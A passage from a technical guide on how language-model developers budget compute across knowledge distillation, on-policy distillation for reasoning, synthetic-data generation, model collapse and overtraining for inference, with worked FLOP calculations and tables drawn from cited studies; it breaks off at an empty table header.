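The study gives its break-even budgets only as curves, but they can be calculated from its constants. This example assumes a student with 1 billion parameters and an existing teacher with 2 billion, trained on 512 billion tokens. The teacher's inference counts towards the compute used for distillation.

| Student's tokens | Compute to distil (FLOP) | Compute to reach the same error directly (FLOP) |
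|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 100 billion | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 500 billion | 5.0 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^21 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, distillation saves a third of the compute. The saving is gone at 100 tokens per parameter, and at 500 distillation takes over 50% more compute than direct training. The break-even point is rough, because a 1% error in the predicted loss would move it a long way. But developers now commonly train small models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and in that range distillation needs a carefully chosen teacher if the compute for the teacher's inference is counted.

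Distillation can save compute overall if the developer reuses the teacher's outputs. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and trains many such students on 100 billion tokens each, every student after the first takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of about 10^21. At that rate, the savings would equal the compute used to train and run the teacher after about 17 students, or fewer if the teacher also serves customers.

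In the running example, the teacher is too large for the student. Extrapolated well beyond the models it was fitted to, the law predicts an error of 1.898 for a distilled student and 1.901 for one trained directly on the same trillion tokens. With the compute used to run the teacher, the developer could instead train the student on 18 trillion tokens and reach an error of 1.835. A teacher of about 28 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would lower the distilled student's error to 1.884 and need a fourteenth of the inference compute.

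These comparisons assume that the developer has more text to train on. Without more text, extra compute improves direct training less, which favours distillation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, on a fixed amount of data, even self-distillation, in which the teacher is no larger than the student, can beat well-tuned direct training.

Some of the largest models are trained partly to serve as teachers. Busbridge and colleagues observe that developers of recent distilled families, such as Google's Gemma, either trained a large model purely as a teacher or reused one they already had, and that none has reported how it accounted for total compute when choosing the teacher's size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and its students have 17 billion, so running Behemoth separately over each student's training text would take 5.6 times as much compute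 as training the student. For one student, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta avoided most of this extra compute by collecting most of the teacher's probabilities during Behemoth's own training, which already required those forward passes.

### Splitting a large budget

For a developer who must pay for everything, Busbridge and colleagues give the best division of a budget.

| Student | Up to about 10^21 FLOP | About 10^25 FLOP and above |
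|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Mostly teacher training | Half student training and half teacher inference, with much less for teacher training |
| About 10 billion parameters or more | Mostly student training | A third each for student training, teacher inference and teacher training |

A small student soon approaches the lowest error its size allows, so at 10^25 FLOP it needs a very long training run with a modest teacher. A larger student can still gain from a better teacher, which justifies putting more compute into the teacher. An even split of compute between student training and teacher inference implies a teacher about three times the student's size. But the study's text describes the best teacher as only slightly larger than the student, so the shares are best treated as approximate.

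They are also a long extrapolation from the study's experiments. Training the study's largest model on its largest number of tokens would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.4% of 10^25 FLOP.

### How well the law holds up

The study by Busbridge and colleagues has other limits besides its scale. They used one dataset, and repeated parts of it in the longest runs. Their law predicts next-token error, which closely tracked scores on simple English tests. They could not check whether it also tracks scores on harder tests, because most of the models did little better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU, a broad exam. They also did not test training on text written by the teacher. They expect their broader findings to apply there but say they can't be sure.

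Developers save storage by keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens, but this made students worse unless training also used the actual next token. The best temperature was 1, far below the 20 that Hinton and his colleagues used for handwritten digits. The proposed explanation is that a sentence often has many good continuations, so the teacher's ordinary probabilities already contain the information the student needs.

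*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* is the most direct later test. It trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. Each student learned from both its teacher's next-token probabilities and the actual next token, mixed in the proportion that worked best for that teacher.

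On text like the training data, the teacher's error predicted the student's improvement regardless of the teacher's size, as the law claims, when the teacher's probabilities carried most of the weight. It did not predict improvement on other kinds of text or on benchmarks. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's benchmark scores by 4.3%, while the one with 8 billion raised them by only 2.8%. The 8-billion-parameter teacher improved benchmark scores more when it had been trained on 30 billion tokens than on 300 billion. Even a teacher smaller and less trained than the student raised the student's benchmark scores by 1.3%, although it slightly worsened the student's predictions on text like the training data. A developer who chooses a teacher by its error alone may therefore choose the wrong one.

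The study compares students trained on the same number of tokens, which leaves out the compute used for the teacher's inference. Its figures for directly trained models also allow a comparison by compute. Perplexity in the next table is the exponential of the average error, so a larger reduction is better. All changes are relative to direct training on 50 billion tokens, which takes 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

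| How the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained | Compute without teacher training (FLOP) | Perplexity reduction, familiar text | Perplexity reduction, other text | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from 8 billion parameters (100 billion tokens) | 1.3 × 10^21 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Distilled from 1.7 billion parameters (300 billion tokens) | 6.8 × 10^20 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| Directly, on 80 billion tokens | 8.2 × 10^20 | 5.7% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
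| Directly, on 100 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10^21 | 8.2% | 11.5% | 4.5% |

The gains for direct training are calculated from average scores, whereas the study averages the gains on separate tests, so small differences between them mean little. Still, direct training on 100 billion tokens beats distillation from the large teacher on every measure and uses less compute. Distillation from the small, long-trained teacher does better, roughly matching direct training on 80 billion tokens outside familiar text with a sixth less compute. This agrees with the advice to use a small, overtrained teacher when the compute budget has to cover inference.

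Error and benchmark averages can also miss changes in what a model is good at. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) found that distilled models gained much more from extra computation when answering, but were weaker at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. The loss was clearest in tasks that depend on finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying what followed it. Next-token error may therefore understate the benefit of distillation for a model meant for long chains of reasoning and overstate it for one that has to learn from its prompt.

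### Reasoning models

The scaling law does not cover reasoning because, as Song and Zheng point out, it describes pre-training on existing text. A developer who wants a small model to solve hard problems usually starts from a pre-trained model, then either trains it with reinforcement learning or distils from a teacher that was trained that way.

DeepSeek-AI compared distillation with direct training when it released R1, its large reasoning model, in 2025. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same starting model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. These scores don't account for the compute used to train R1 and generate its answers. They are also weak evidence of how the small model would perform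 after a longer or better-designed reinforcement learning run.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text written by the student, for Qwen3 and reported each method's chip-hours as well as its scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures.

| Method | Score on AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
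| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation took a tenth of the chip time and scored higher, though only by about two problems on a 30-problem contest. The 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, because an H100 running at its theoretical maximum for that long would perform 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on only about 135 billion tokens. It is unclear whether the hours include running the teacher to score the student's text.

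Distillation saves compute compared with reinforcement learning because a teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites experiments in which a model that served as its own teacher needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than GRPO. It also used shorter texts and smaller batches, so it needed 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

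On-policy distillation can also take less compute than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses the experiment as a case study, fine-tuning on answers to 400,000 prompts gave a score of 60% on AIME 2024, and the lab extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. Thinking Machines reported that on-policy distillation raised the 60% model to 70% in about 150 steps. It calculated a ninefold saving in compute when leaving out the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, and about a thirtyfold saving when including it.

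Both ratios count the teacher's scoring as part of the compute for on-policy distillation, but neither includes the teacher's training. They also compare a measured result with an extrapolated one. The teacher's identity is somewhat uncertain, since *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that the main text names a 32-billion-parameter model and a footnote names one with 8 billion. Scoring with the larger model would take four times as much compute.

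These results show that learning from an existing teacher takes little compute, but someone has to train the teacher first. If reinforcement learning takes four times as many GPU-hours for a teacher with four times the parameters, then at Qwen3's figures the teacher's run would take about 72,000 hours, and each distilled student would save about 16,000. The developer would need to distil at least five students to save compute overall, unless the teacher had other uses.

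A developer might reduce that cost by training a small expert and using it to teach larger models. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a mathematics expert at each of five sizes by reinforcement learning, then distilled every expert into a fresh model of every size. Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up better than it. A small expert therefore transfers some of its skill, but the 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher, compared with 87.3% with the largest.

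When teacher and student were the same size, the student's best score during distillation was within half a percentage point of the final score from direct reinforcement learning at every size. Comparing a best score with a final score slightly favours distillation.

The capacity gap appeared again. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Bao and colleagues also found that the teacher's size mattered as well as its score, whereas the pre-training law depends on the teacher only through its error. When two teachers had equal scores and neither was larger than the student, the smaller one produced the better student. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the teacher's size at the same score raises the student's remaining error by about a fifth. These results come from one model family, fairly easy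 mathematics and a single run for each pair.

### A decision procedure

1. List the teachers that already exist or will be trained for another purpose. If there are none and only one student is planned, train it directly. For a reasoning model, that means reinforcement learning on the model itself.
2. For pre-training, work out the teacher's inference as a multiple of student training, N_T/(3N_S), or treat it as zero if the probabilities are already stored. Then calculate how many tokens direct training could use for the same total, and check that this much good text exists.
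3. Run short trials with several teachers, including a long-trained one close to the student's size. Compare each with direct training at equal compute, on the tasks the model will perform as well as on next-token error.
4. If the final run will be much longer than the trials, check whether distillation's lead shrinks as the trials get longer. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to direct training later, but leave testing that to future work.
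5. For reasoning, use on-policy distillation if the teacher's token probabilities are available, and fine-tune on its written answers if they are not. If the developer must first create the expert, add its reinforcement learning to the cost and divide the total by the number of students that will use it.

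## How to choose the model that writes synthetic data, and how much to write

For the same compute, a small model often writes more useful training text than a large one, as long as there is a reliable way to check its output. In pre-training, the size of the model that writes the data matters little above a few billion parameters, and rewriting web pages works better than composing new text. How much synthetic text to write depends mainly on what the student model must do well and how much human-written text the developer has.

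### Weak and strong writers at equal compute

A strong teacher is right more often per attempt, but a weaker one can make more attempts with the same compute. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested which matters more. To write S solutions of W tokens to each of n problems, a model with P parameters uses n × S × W × 2P FLOP. If two models have the same budget and write solutions of the same length, n and W cancel, which leaves

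S_weak = S_strong × P_strong / P_weak.

Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters wrote the solutions. On the same budget, the smaller model could write three times as many as the larger one. It wrote 3 solutions per problem at the low budget and 30 at the high budget, while the larger model wrote 1 and 10. The problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned three models on the rest.

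They compared the data on three measures. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. If a model has written M solutions to a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that k solutions picked at random include a correct one is

1 − C(M−c, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Coverage is the average of this over all problems. Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The false positive rate is the share of kept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

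On MATH, the smaller model's coverage was 11% higher at the low budget and 6% higher at the high one, and its diversity was 86% and 125% higher. Its false positive rate was also 7% higher when the researchers graded a sample by hand. The lead in coverage shrinks as the budget grows because, with enough attempts, both models solve most of the problems they can. For example, if the smaller model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the larger one in 40%, three attempts by the smaller model have a 49% chance of including a success, against 40% for one attempt by the larger. With 30 and 10 attempts, both chances exceed 99%.

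The next table gives the relative gain in accuracy from training on the weak model's solutions instead of the strong model's.

| Model trained on the solutions | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B (the weak writer) | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | None |
| Gemma 2 27B (the strong writer) | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

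Even the strong model learned more from the weak model's solutions than from its own, but this required the weak model to write more solutions per problem. When each model wrote only one, the strong model's data gave better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that comparisons of this kind explain why developers had preferred to generate data with strong models.

They repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and matched them on price instead of FLOPs because Google hasn't published their sizes. Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro. The three trained models were 11% to 32% more accurate, in relative terms, with Flash's data than with Pro's. With 5 Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the price, the gain was 6% to 19%. Results on programming problems were mixed. At the high budget, where the two Gemma models that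 wrote the data had similar coverage, the 7-billion-parameter student did better with the strong model's programs.

These results don't settle the question for reasoning models. The sampling formula assumes that both writers use the same number of tokens, which is reasonable for short solutions but not for models that think at length before they answer. The number of attempts depends on parameters times tokens per attempt (P × W), so a 9-billion-parameter model that needs three times as many tokens per attempt as a 27-billion-parameter one gets no more attempts from the same compute. The on-policy experiments by Bao and colleagues offer some related evidence, since their largest student did much better with a large expert than with a small one. But in those experiments the student wrote the text, and the small expert got no extra attempts to make up for using less compute.

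### Writers for pre-training text

Pre-training needs far more text than fine-tuning, so the size of the model that writes it affects total compute more. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the question from that year, with over a trillion tokens generated. In most of its tests, a model rewrote educational web pages, and a student with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The study also varied the sizes of both models. The table shows the students' average scores out of 100 on 12 benchmarks when Google's Gemma 3 models rewrote the pages as worked maths problems.

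| Student | 270M writer | 1B writer | 4B writer | 12B writer | 27B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

A model with 1 billion parameters writes clearly better synthetic data than one with 270 million, but larger models bring no consistent gain. The 12-billion-parameter model led by 0.21 when its data trained the largest student, but this could be chance, because repeated runs with different random starting points varied by 0.16 to 0.49. Larger models did help with one demanding prompt, which required planning the rewrite before writing it.

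Other studies found gains from writers larger than 1 billion parameters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters as writers for a 1-billion-parameter student. The 8-billion writer consistently beat the 3-billion one, and the 70-billion writer did no better than the 8-billion one or slightly worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports only marginal gains from an 8-billion writer over a 3-billion one. Across the three studies, the gains stopped at 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, probably because the prompts and model families differed, and none of the studies found a reason to use a very large writer.

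A model's family can matter more than its size. Niklaus and colleagues compared six models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for writing synthetic data. They got an average score of 16.55 with SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, and between 14.49 and 15.54 with the other five. Hugging Face had fine-tuned SmolLM2 on rewriting tasks, which may explain the difference.

In the running example, suppose the developer replaces the 8-billion-parameter student's trillion training tokens with rewritten web pages of the same length. A 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP to read the originals and write the new versions, or about 14% of the student's training compute. The 400-billion-parameter teacher would need 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the student's training compute.

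Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to write FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours on H100 chips. By their figures, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 352,000 hours to write the 400 billion tokens of an earlier dataset, REWIRE. Applying the 2N rule to the written tokens alone implies that the chips ran at 3% of their maximum for FinePhrase and 4% for REWIRE. Counting the compute used to read the source pages would raise both figures, perhaps doubling them, but the 10% assumed earlier for generation may still be too high.

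### Rewriting pages or composing new text

Kang and colleagues compared rewriting web pages with composing new text in over 1,000 training runs, using student models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the synthetic data by restating unfiltered web pages in clear prose, turning them into questions and answers, or composing textbook chapters around keywords taken from the web.

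Students trained only on rewritten text did no better than students trained on the original web pages, and students trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. Mixing either kind with web pages worked better. With one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages, students at the larger data budgets reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than with web pages alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks never did.

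DatologyAI found that summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia, a dataset of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a much larger model. Much of the benefit of such text may therefore come from packing more information into each token, which a small model can do, rather than from the larger model's knowledge.

The format of the rewrite also matters. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14 on average, below the 13.77 from DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset. Tutorials scored 14.30, FAQs 14.45, tables 14.83 and maths problems 15.31. With the same student, scores spanned a wider range across these formats than across all the writing models of 1 billion parameters or more. A developer with limited time should therefore test different prompts before trying larger writing models.

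### How many versions to write

When source documents are scarce, a developer can write several versions of each. Extra versions take less compute than the first if the software saves the model's internal state after reading the document. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewrites average 708 tokens and their sources 1,243, so reading the source takes more compute than writing one version. Producing a single version takes about 5.5N FLOP per written token, including the reading, where N is the writing model's parameter count. If ten versions share one reading, each written token takes about 2.4N.

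Whether the extra versions help depends on how much new content they add. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 25 to 150 questions from each of 2,000 web documents about mathematics. One method extracted the concepts in a document and recombined them into new questions, and another combined concepts from several documents. Accuracy was still rising at 150 questions per document. When the researchers instead paraphrased about 6,500 existing questions to produce the same total number, accuracy levelled off sooner.

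They also fitted a scaling law to a larger set of 7.4 million questions and answers:

L(D) = B/(D₀ + D^β) + E.

L is the error rate on MATH after fine-tuning on D synthetic tokens, and D₀ represents what the student had already learned about the subject in pre-training. B, β and E are fitted constants. Qin and colleagues conclude that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens, but their largest measured dataset had 4.5 billion, so the plateau is extrapolated to about 67 times that size. Oddly, the law also predicts that the 3-billion-parameter student will be slightly ahead of the 8-billion-parameter one at 1 trillion tokens, with 83.1% accuracy against 82.6%, although the larger student was 11 percentage points ahead in the last measurement. The study gives stronger evidence that more synthetic maths helps up to a few billion tokens than that it stops helping at any particular point.

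Its law also leaves out the compute for writing the data. Writing the answers with a 72-billion-parameter model took about as many FLOP as training the 8-billion-parameter student on them for three passes, and about eight times as many as the same training for the 1-billion-parameter student.

### What a checker changes

Extra attempts are most useful when the developer can tell which ones succeeded. With a reliable checker, a model with P parameters that writes W tokens per attempt and succeeds in a share p of attempts needs about 2PW/p FLOP per correct solution. For attempts of the same length, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needs less compute per correct solution than the 27-billion-parameter one if its success rate is more than a third as high. Without a checker, every attempt goes into the training data, and making more attempts doesn't reduce the share that is wrong, 1 − p.

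Bansal and colleagues tested this by hiding the correct answers to MATH. More than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma writers were wrong, and training students on all of them gave slightly better results with the stronger writer's data, reversing the earlier finding. The Gemini models were wrong 40% to 48% of the time, and the weaker writer's data still gave better results. But generating more solutions could now make results worse, as two of the three students did better with 5 unchecked Flash solutions per problem than with 35.

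The researchers also tried a language model as the judge, which cut the share of Gemma solutions that were wrong to about 25%. If the judge accepted every correct solution, it also accepted roughly one in six of the wrong ones. Students still did slightly better when trained on the strong writer's judged solutions, so an imperfect judge didn't restore the weak writer's advantage for these models.

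Checks based on the task itself are stricter, but each has gaps. Comparing final answers requires problems with known answers and ignores the reasoning. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, miss any fault that those inputs don't trigger. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so it rejects correct conclusions reached by bad reasoning. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, and the model has to write its solutions in a formal language.

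The main drawback of such checks is the compute used for the attempts they reject. If 65% of solutions are wrong and the developer discards them, the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the running example would use 48 times as much compute as training the student, up from 17 times if the developer kept every solution. A developer can limit the waste by stopping once a problem has enough correct solutions, but should keep more than one. In the Gemma experiments, students trained on all the correct solutions to a problem did better than students trained on only one.

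### The best share of synthetic text

Most research on mixing treats synthetic text as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, instead include the compute for rewriting in the budget. If a share R of the student's D tokens is rewritten text, a student with N parameters and a rewriter with N_r parameters together need

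C = 6ND + 4N_r RD.

The second term covers reading each source and writing a version of the same length. The researchers then used students trained with 11 different shares of SmolLM2's rewrites to fit a scaling law in which the lowest achievable error depends on R. For each budget, the law gives the values of N, D and R that minimize predicted error.

For general web text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. The best students at small budgets are small, so rewriting with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute compared with training them. At 10^22 FLOP the student had 22 billion parameters, and rewriting added less than 2% to its training compute. Roberts and colleagues trained four students of this size, with rewritten shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The student with the 32% share had the lowest error, within 1.1% of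 the prediction.

Studies that seem to disagree about the best share have mostly measured different things.

| Study | Measure | Best share of rewritten text | Rewriting included in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Next-token error on varied English text | About 30% | No |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60–80% | No |
| Roberts and colleagues | Next-token error on varied web text | Up to 32% | Yes |
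| Roberts and colleagues | Error on answers to general questions | Up to 77% | Yes |
| Roberts and colleagues | Error on maths and code | 100% | Yes |

Roberts and colleagues found that the best share for one set of rewrites can differ greatly between tests. Their figures for web text and general questions are the limits that the fitted law approaches at large budgets. Rewrites in the form of questions, tables and worked problems resemble benchmark questions more than they resemble ordinary web pages, which probably explains why Niklaus and colleagues found a higher best share than Kang and colleagues. The 30% figure is also approximate, because Kang and colleagues tested 20%, 33%, 50% and 67%, among other shares, but nothing between 20% and 33%.

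The share for maths and code is 100% because SmolLM2 had trained on good maths and code data that the web pages in the experiment lacked. Its rewrites passed on some of that knowledge. The formula leaves out the compute used to train SmolLM2, which was about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 times the budget of the largest student. A developer who had to train the rewriter first would get a very different answer.

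Counting the compute for rewriting also reduces some published savings. Kang and colleagues' mixture with one-third rewritten text speeds up training 5 to 10 times. With a 1-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter writer, rewriting raises the compute per training token about 2.6 times, so total compute would fall by a factor of about two to four. *BeyondWeb* reports a speed-up of 7.7 times over a lightly filtered web dataset for an 8-billion-parameter student. If another 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 40% of the tokens, total compute would fall by a factor of about six. But DatologyAI rewrote pages from a better-filtered dataset than the comparison set, so part of this gain probably comes from choosing better pages. Against a synthetic dataset that also started from selected pages, the speed-up was 2.7 times.

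These shares assume that human text is plentiful. When it runs out, the alternative to synthetic text is repeating the human text, which helps less with each pass. Roberts and colleagues tested this with only 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained a rewriter the same size as the student on that text, then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. With compute for three passes over the human text, the best share of synthetic text for a 3-billion-parameter student was 13%. With compute for 24 passes, it was 71%, or about 12 rewritten versions of the whole collection. Rewriting then took about a third of the compute. Students trained on the best mixtures beat every student trained on human text alone.

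*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports that the best share grows with the student's size. In runs of 1 trillion tokens, the best share was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model. The larger model wasn't tested above 25%, so its best share could be higher.

### Model collapse

If each new model trains only on text from the previous one, quality can decline over the generations. Shumailov et al. (2024) called this model collapse. A finite training sample contains few examples of rare words and facts, and may omit some entirely. Text from a model trained on that sample contains even fewer, so the next model trains on a narrower set.

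For example, suppose you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. The numbers' average squared distance from their own mean is, on average, 1% smaller than the variance of the curve they came from, so the expected variance falls by 1% per round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37% of the original.

The usual reply is that developers add synthetic data to human data instead of replacing it. If half of the 100 numbers in every round of the same calculation come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value, because the original data keeps restoring the variance lost in copying.

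Some researchers doubt that mixing is enough. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and others in which a small model trained on children's stories collapsed even when only 1% of its training data was synthetic. Kang and colleagues' own results only partly support this. In a single round of training, they saw no decline from rewritten web text, and nearly every mixture or synthetic dataset had a lower projected error limit than web text alone. Textbook-style data did raise the error on many kinds of text, as the theory predicts. The difference makes sense if collapse comes from losing information, because rewriting keeps much of a human page's content, while a textbook-style chapter contains only what the model writing it supplies.

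Niklaus and colleagues also found that keeping some human text helped. Replacing half of the synthetic text with original web pages raised the score from 12.32 to 14.30 for tutorials, but only from 15.20 to 15.31 for maths problems. The gain came mainly from tests of common sense and everyday language.

A good checker also limits collapse, because it adds information that the model writing the data doesn't have. Wrong solutions that fail a test aren't used to train the next model. But a checker only removes text, so it can't bring back rare kinds of solution that the model no longer produces. Repeated rounds of self-training still need a source of variety.

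### Signs that synthetic data is failing

Falling diversity is the easiest sign to measure, and it can occur even when the output is neat. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 maths problems from SmolLM2 with 1,000 from a Qwen3 model of the same size. Every Qwen3 output contained both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions, but SmolLM2's data produced the better student. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen3's began with the same word, "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Across all their tests, rigid formatting had a modest negative correlation with student performance (−0.29). Before training, developers can count distinct openings, compare output lengths and measure how similar the versions of one document are.

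Copied errors are harder to find because they have often already passed a check. One problem in MATH is to find the probability that the product of three dice rolls is 180. A Gemma solution wrongly required the dice to show 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, but still ended with the correct answer of 1/72. The weak writer's data contained more such cases, but Bansal and colleagues found that students trained on it didn't reason wrongly more often than the others. Their estimate relied on another language model as the grader, so people should still read a random sample of the kept solutions, including the steps.

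A third warning sign is a benchmark gain that doesn't carry over to other tests. Qin and colleagues compared their data with OpenMathInstruct-2, which has 14 million examples built from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K. The table shows scores for 8-billion-parameter students.

| Test | OpenMathInstruct-2, 14 million examples | Qin and colleagues, 3.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 88.4 |
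| MATH | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.7 | 30.2 |
| College maths | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 53.5 | 56.9 |

OpenMathInstruct-2 leads only on the two tests it was modelled on. Average scores can hide a similar problem in pre-training. Compared with plain web text, pages rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.25 to 7.66. Developers should therefore keep some tests whose format and source are unrelated to the prompts used to generate the data, and also measure next-token error on ordinary human text.

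## How to divide compute between training a model and running it

The more use a developer expects, the smaller the model should be and the longer it should train. Over its life, a model with N parameters takes about

C = 6N D_train + 2N D_served

Training a model with N parameters on D_train tokens takes about 6 × N × D_train FLOP. Serving it takes about 2 × N × D_served FLOP, where D_served is the number of tokens it reads and writes for users. Serving therefore takes more compute than training once D_served is more than three times D_train.

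### Overtraining

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added serving to the Chinchilla scaling law. They fix the error that the model has to reach, then search for the model size and training length that reach it with the least lifetime compute. In the notation of the basic law, the minimum lies where

aA/N^a = (1 + D_served/(3D_train)) × bB/D_train^b.

With no users, the bracket equals 1, which leaves the ordinary condition for the best model. As D_served grows, the best model gets smaller and its training run gets longer. Sardana and colleagues solve for the exact values numerically. In their main example, a developer wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens.

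| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Serving compute (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^22 |

The smaller model uses 17% less compute in total, and it makes up for its extra training after serving about 600 billion tokens. The higher the target quality, the more tokens a model must serve before the best size changes much. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28% less compute.

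These ratios lie well outside the range used to fit the Chinchilla law, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters to check them. The smallest model's error was still falling, though slowly, at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The other models stopped at 1,000 or fewer. A law fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much more data would help, so the savings from extreme overtraining are probably smaller than the formula predicts.

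The formula also implies a smallest usable model. Below a certain size, the term A/N^a alone exceeds the error the developer will accept above E, and no amount of data can make up for it. With the Chinchilla constants, this limit is about 10% of the compute-optimal size. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their own runs, it is about 4%. De Vries had earlier estimated about 30%, but Sardana and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of a limit at that size.

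The method requires forecasting demand before training starts. It also assumes that two models of equal quality will be used equally, though the smaller one answers faster and may be used more.

### When a student repays its data

Distillation adds a third term to the lifetime cost:

C = 2N_T D_gen + 6N_S D_train + 2N_S D_served,

where D_gen is the number of tokens the teacher generates. The developer pays for generation once, and each later answer then takes less compute if the student replaces a larger model.

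In the running example, generating the data and training the student take 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP together. The 400-billion-parameter teacher would use 8 × 10^11 FLOP per served token, while the 8-billion-parameter student uses 1.6 × 10^10, which saves 7.84 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the student is good enough for the task, the compute saved by serving it instead of the teacher equals the compute used to produce it after about 2.1 trillion tokens.

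| Served tokens | Teacher answers (FLOP) | Student answers, including its production (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
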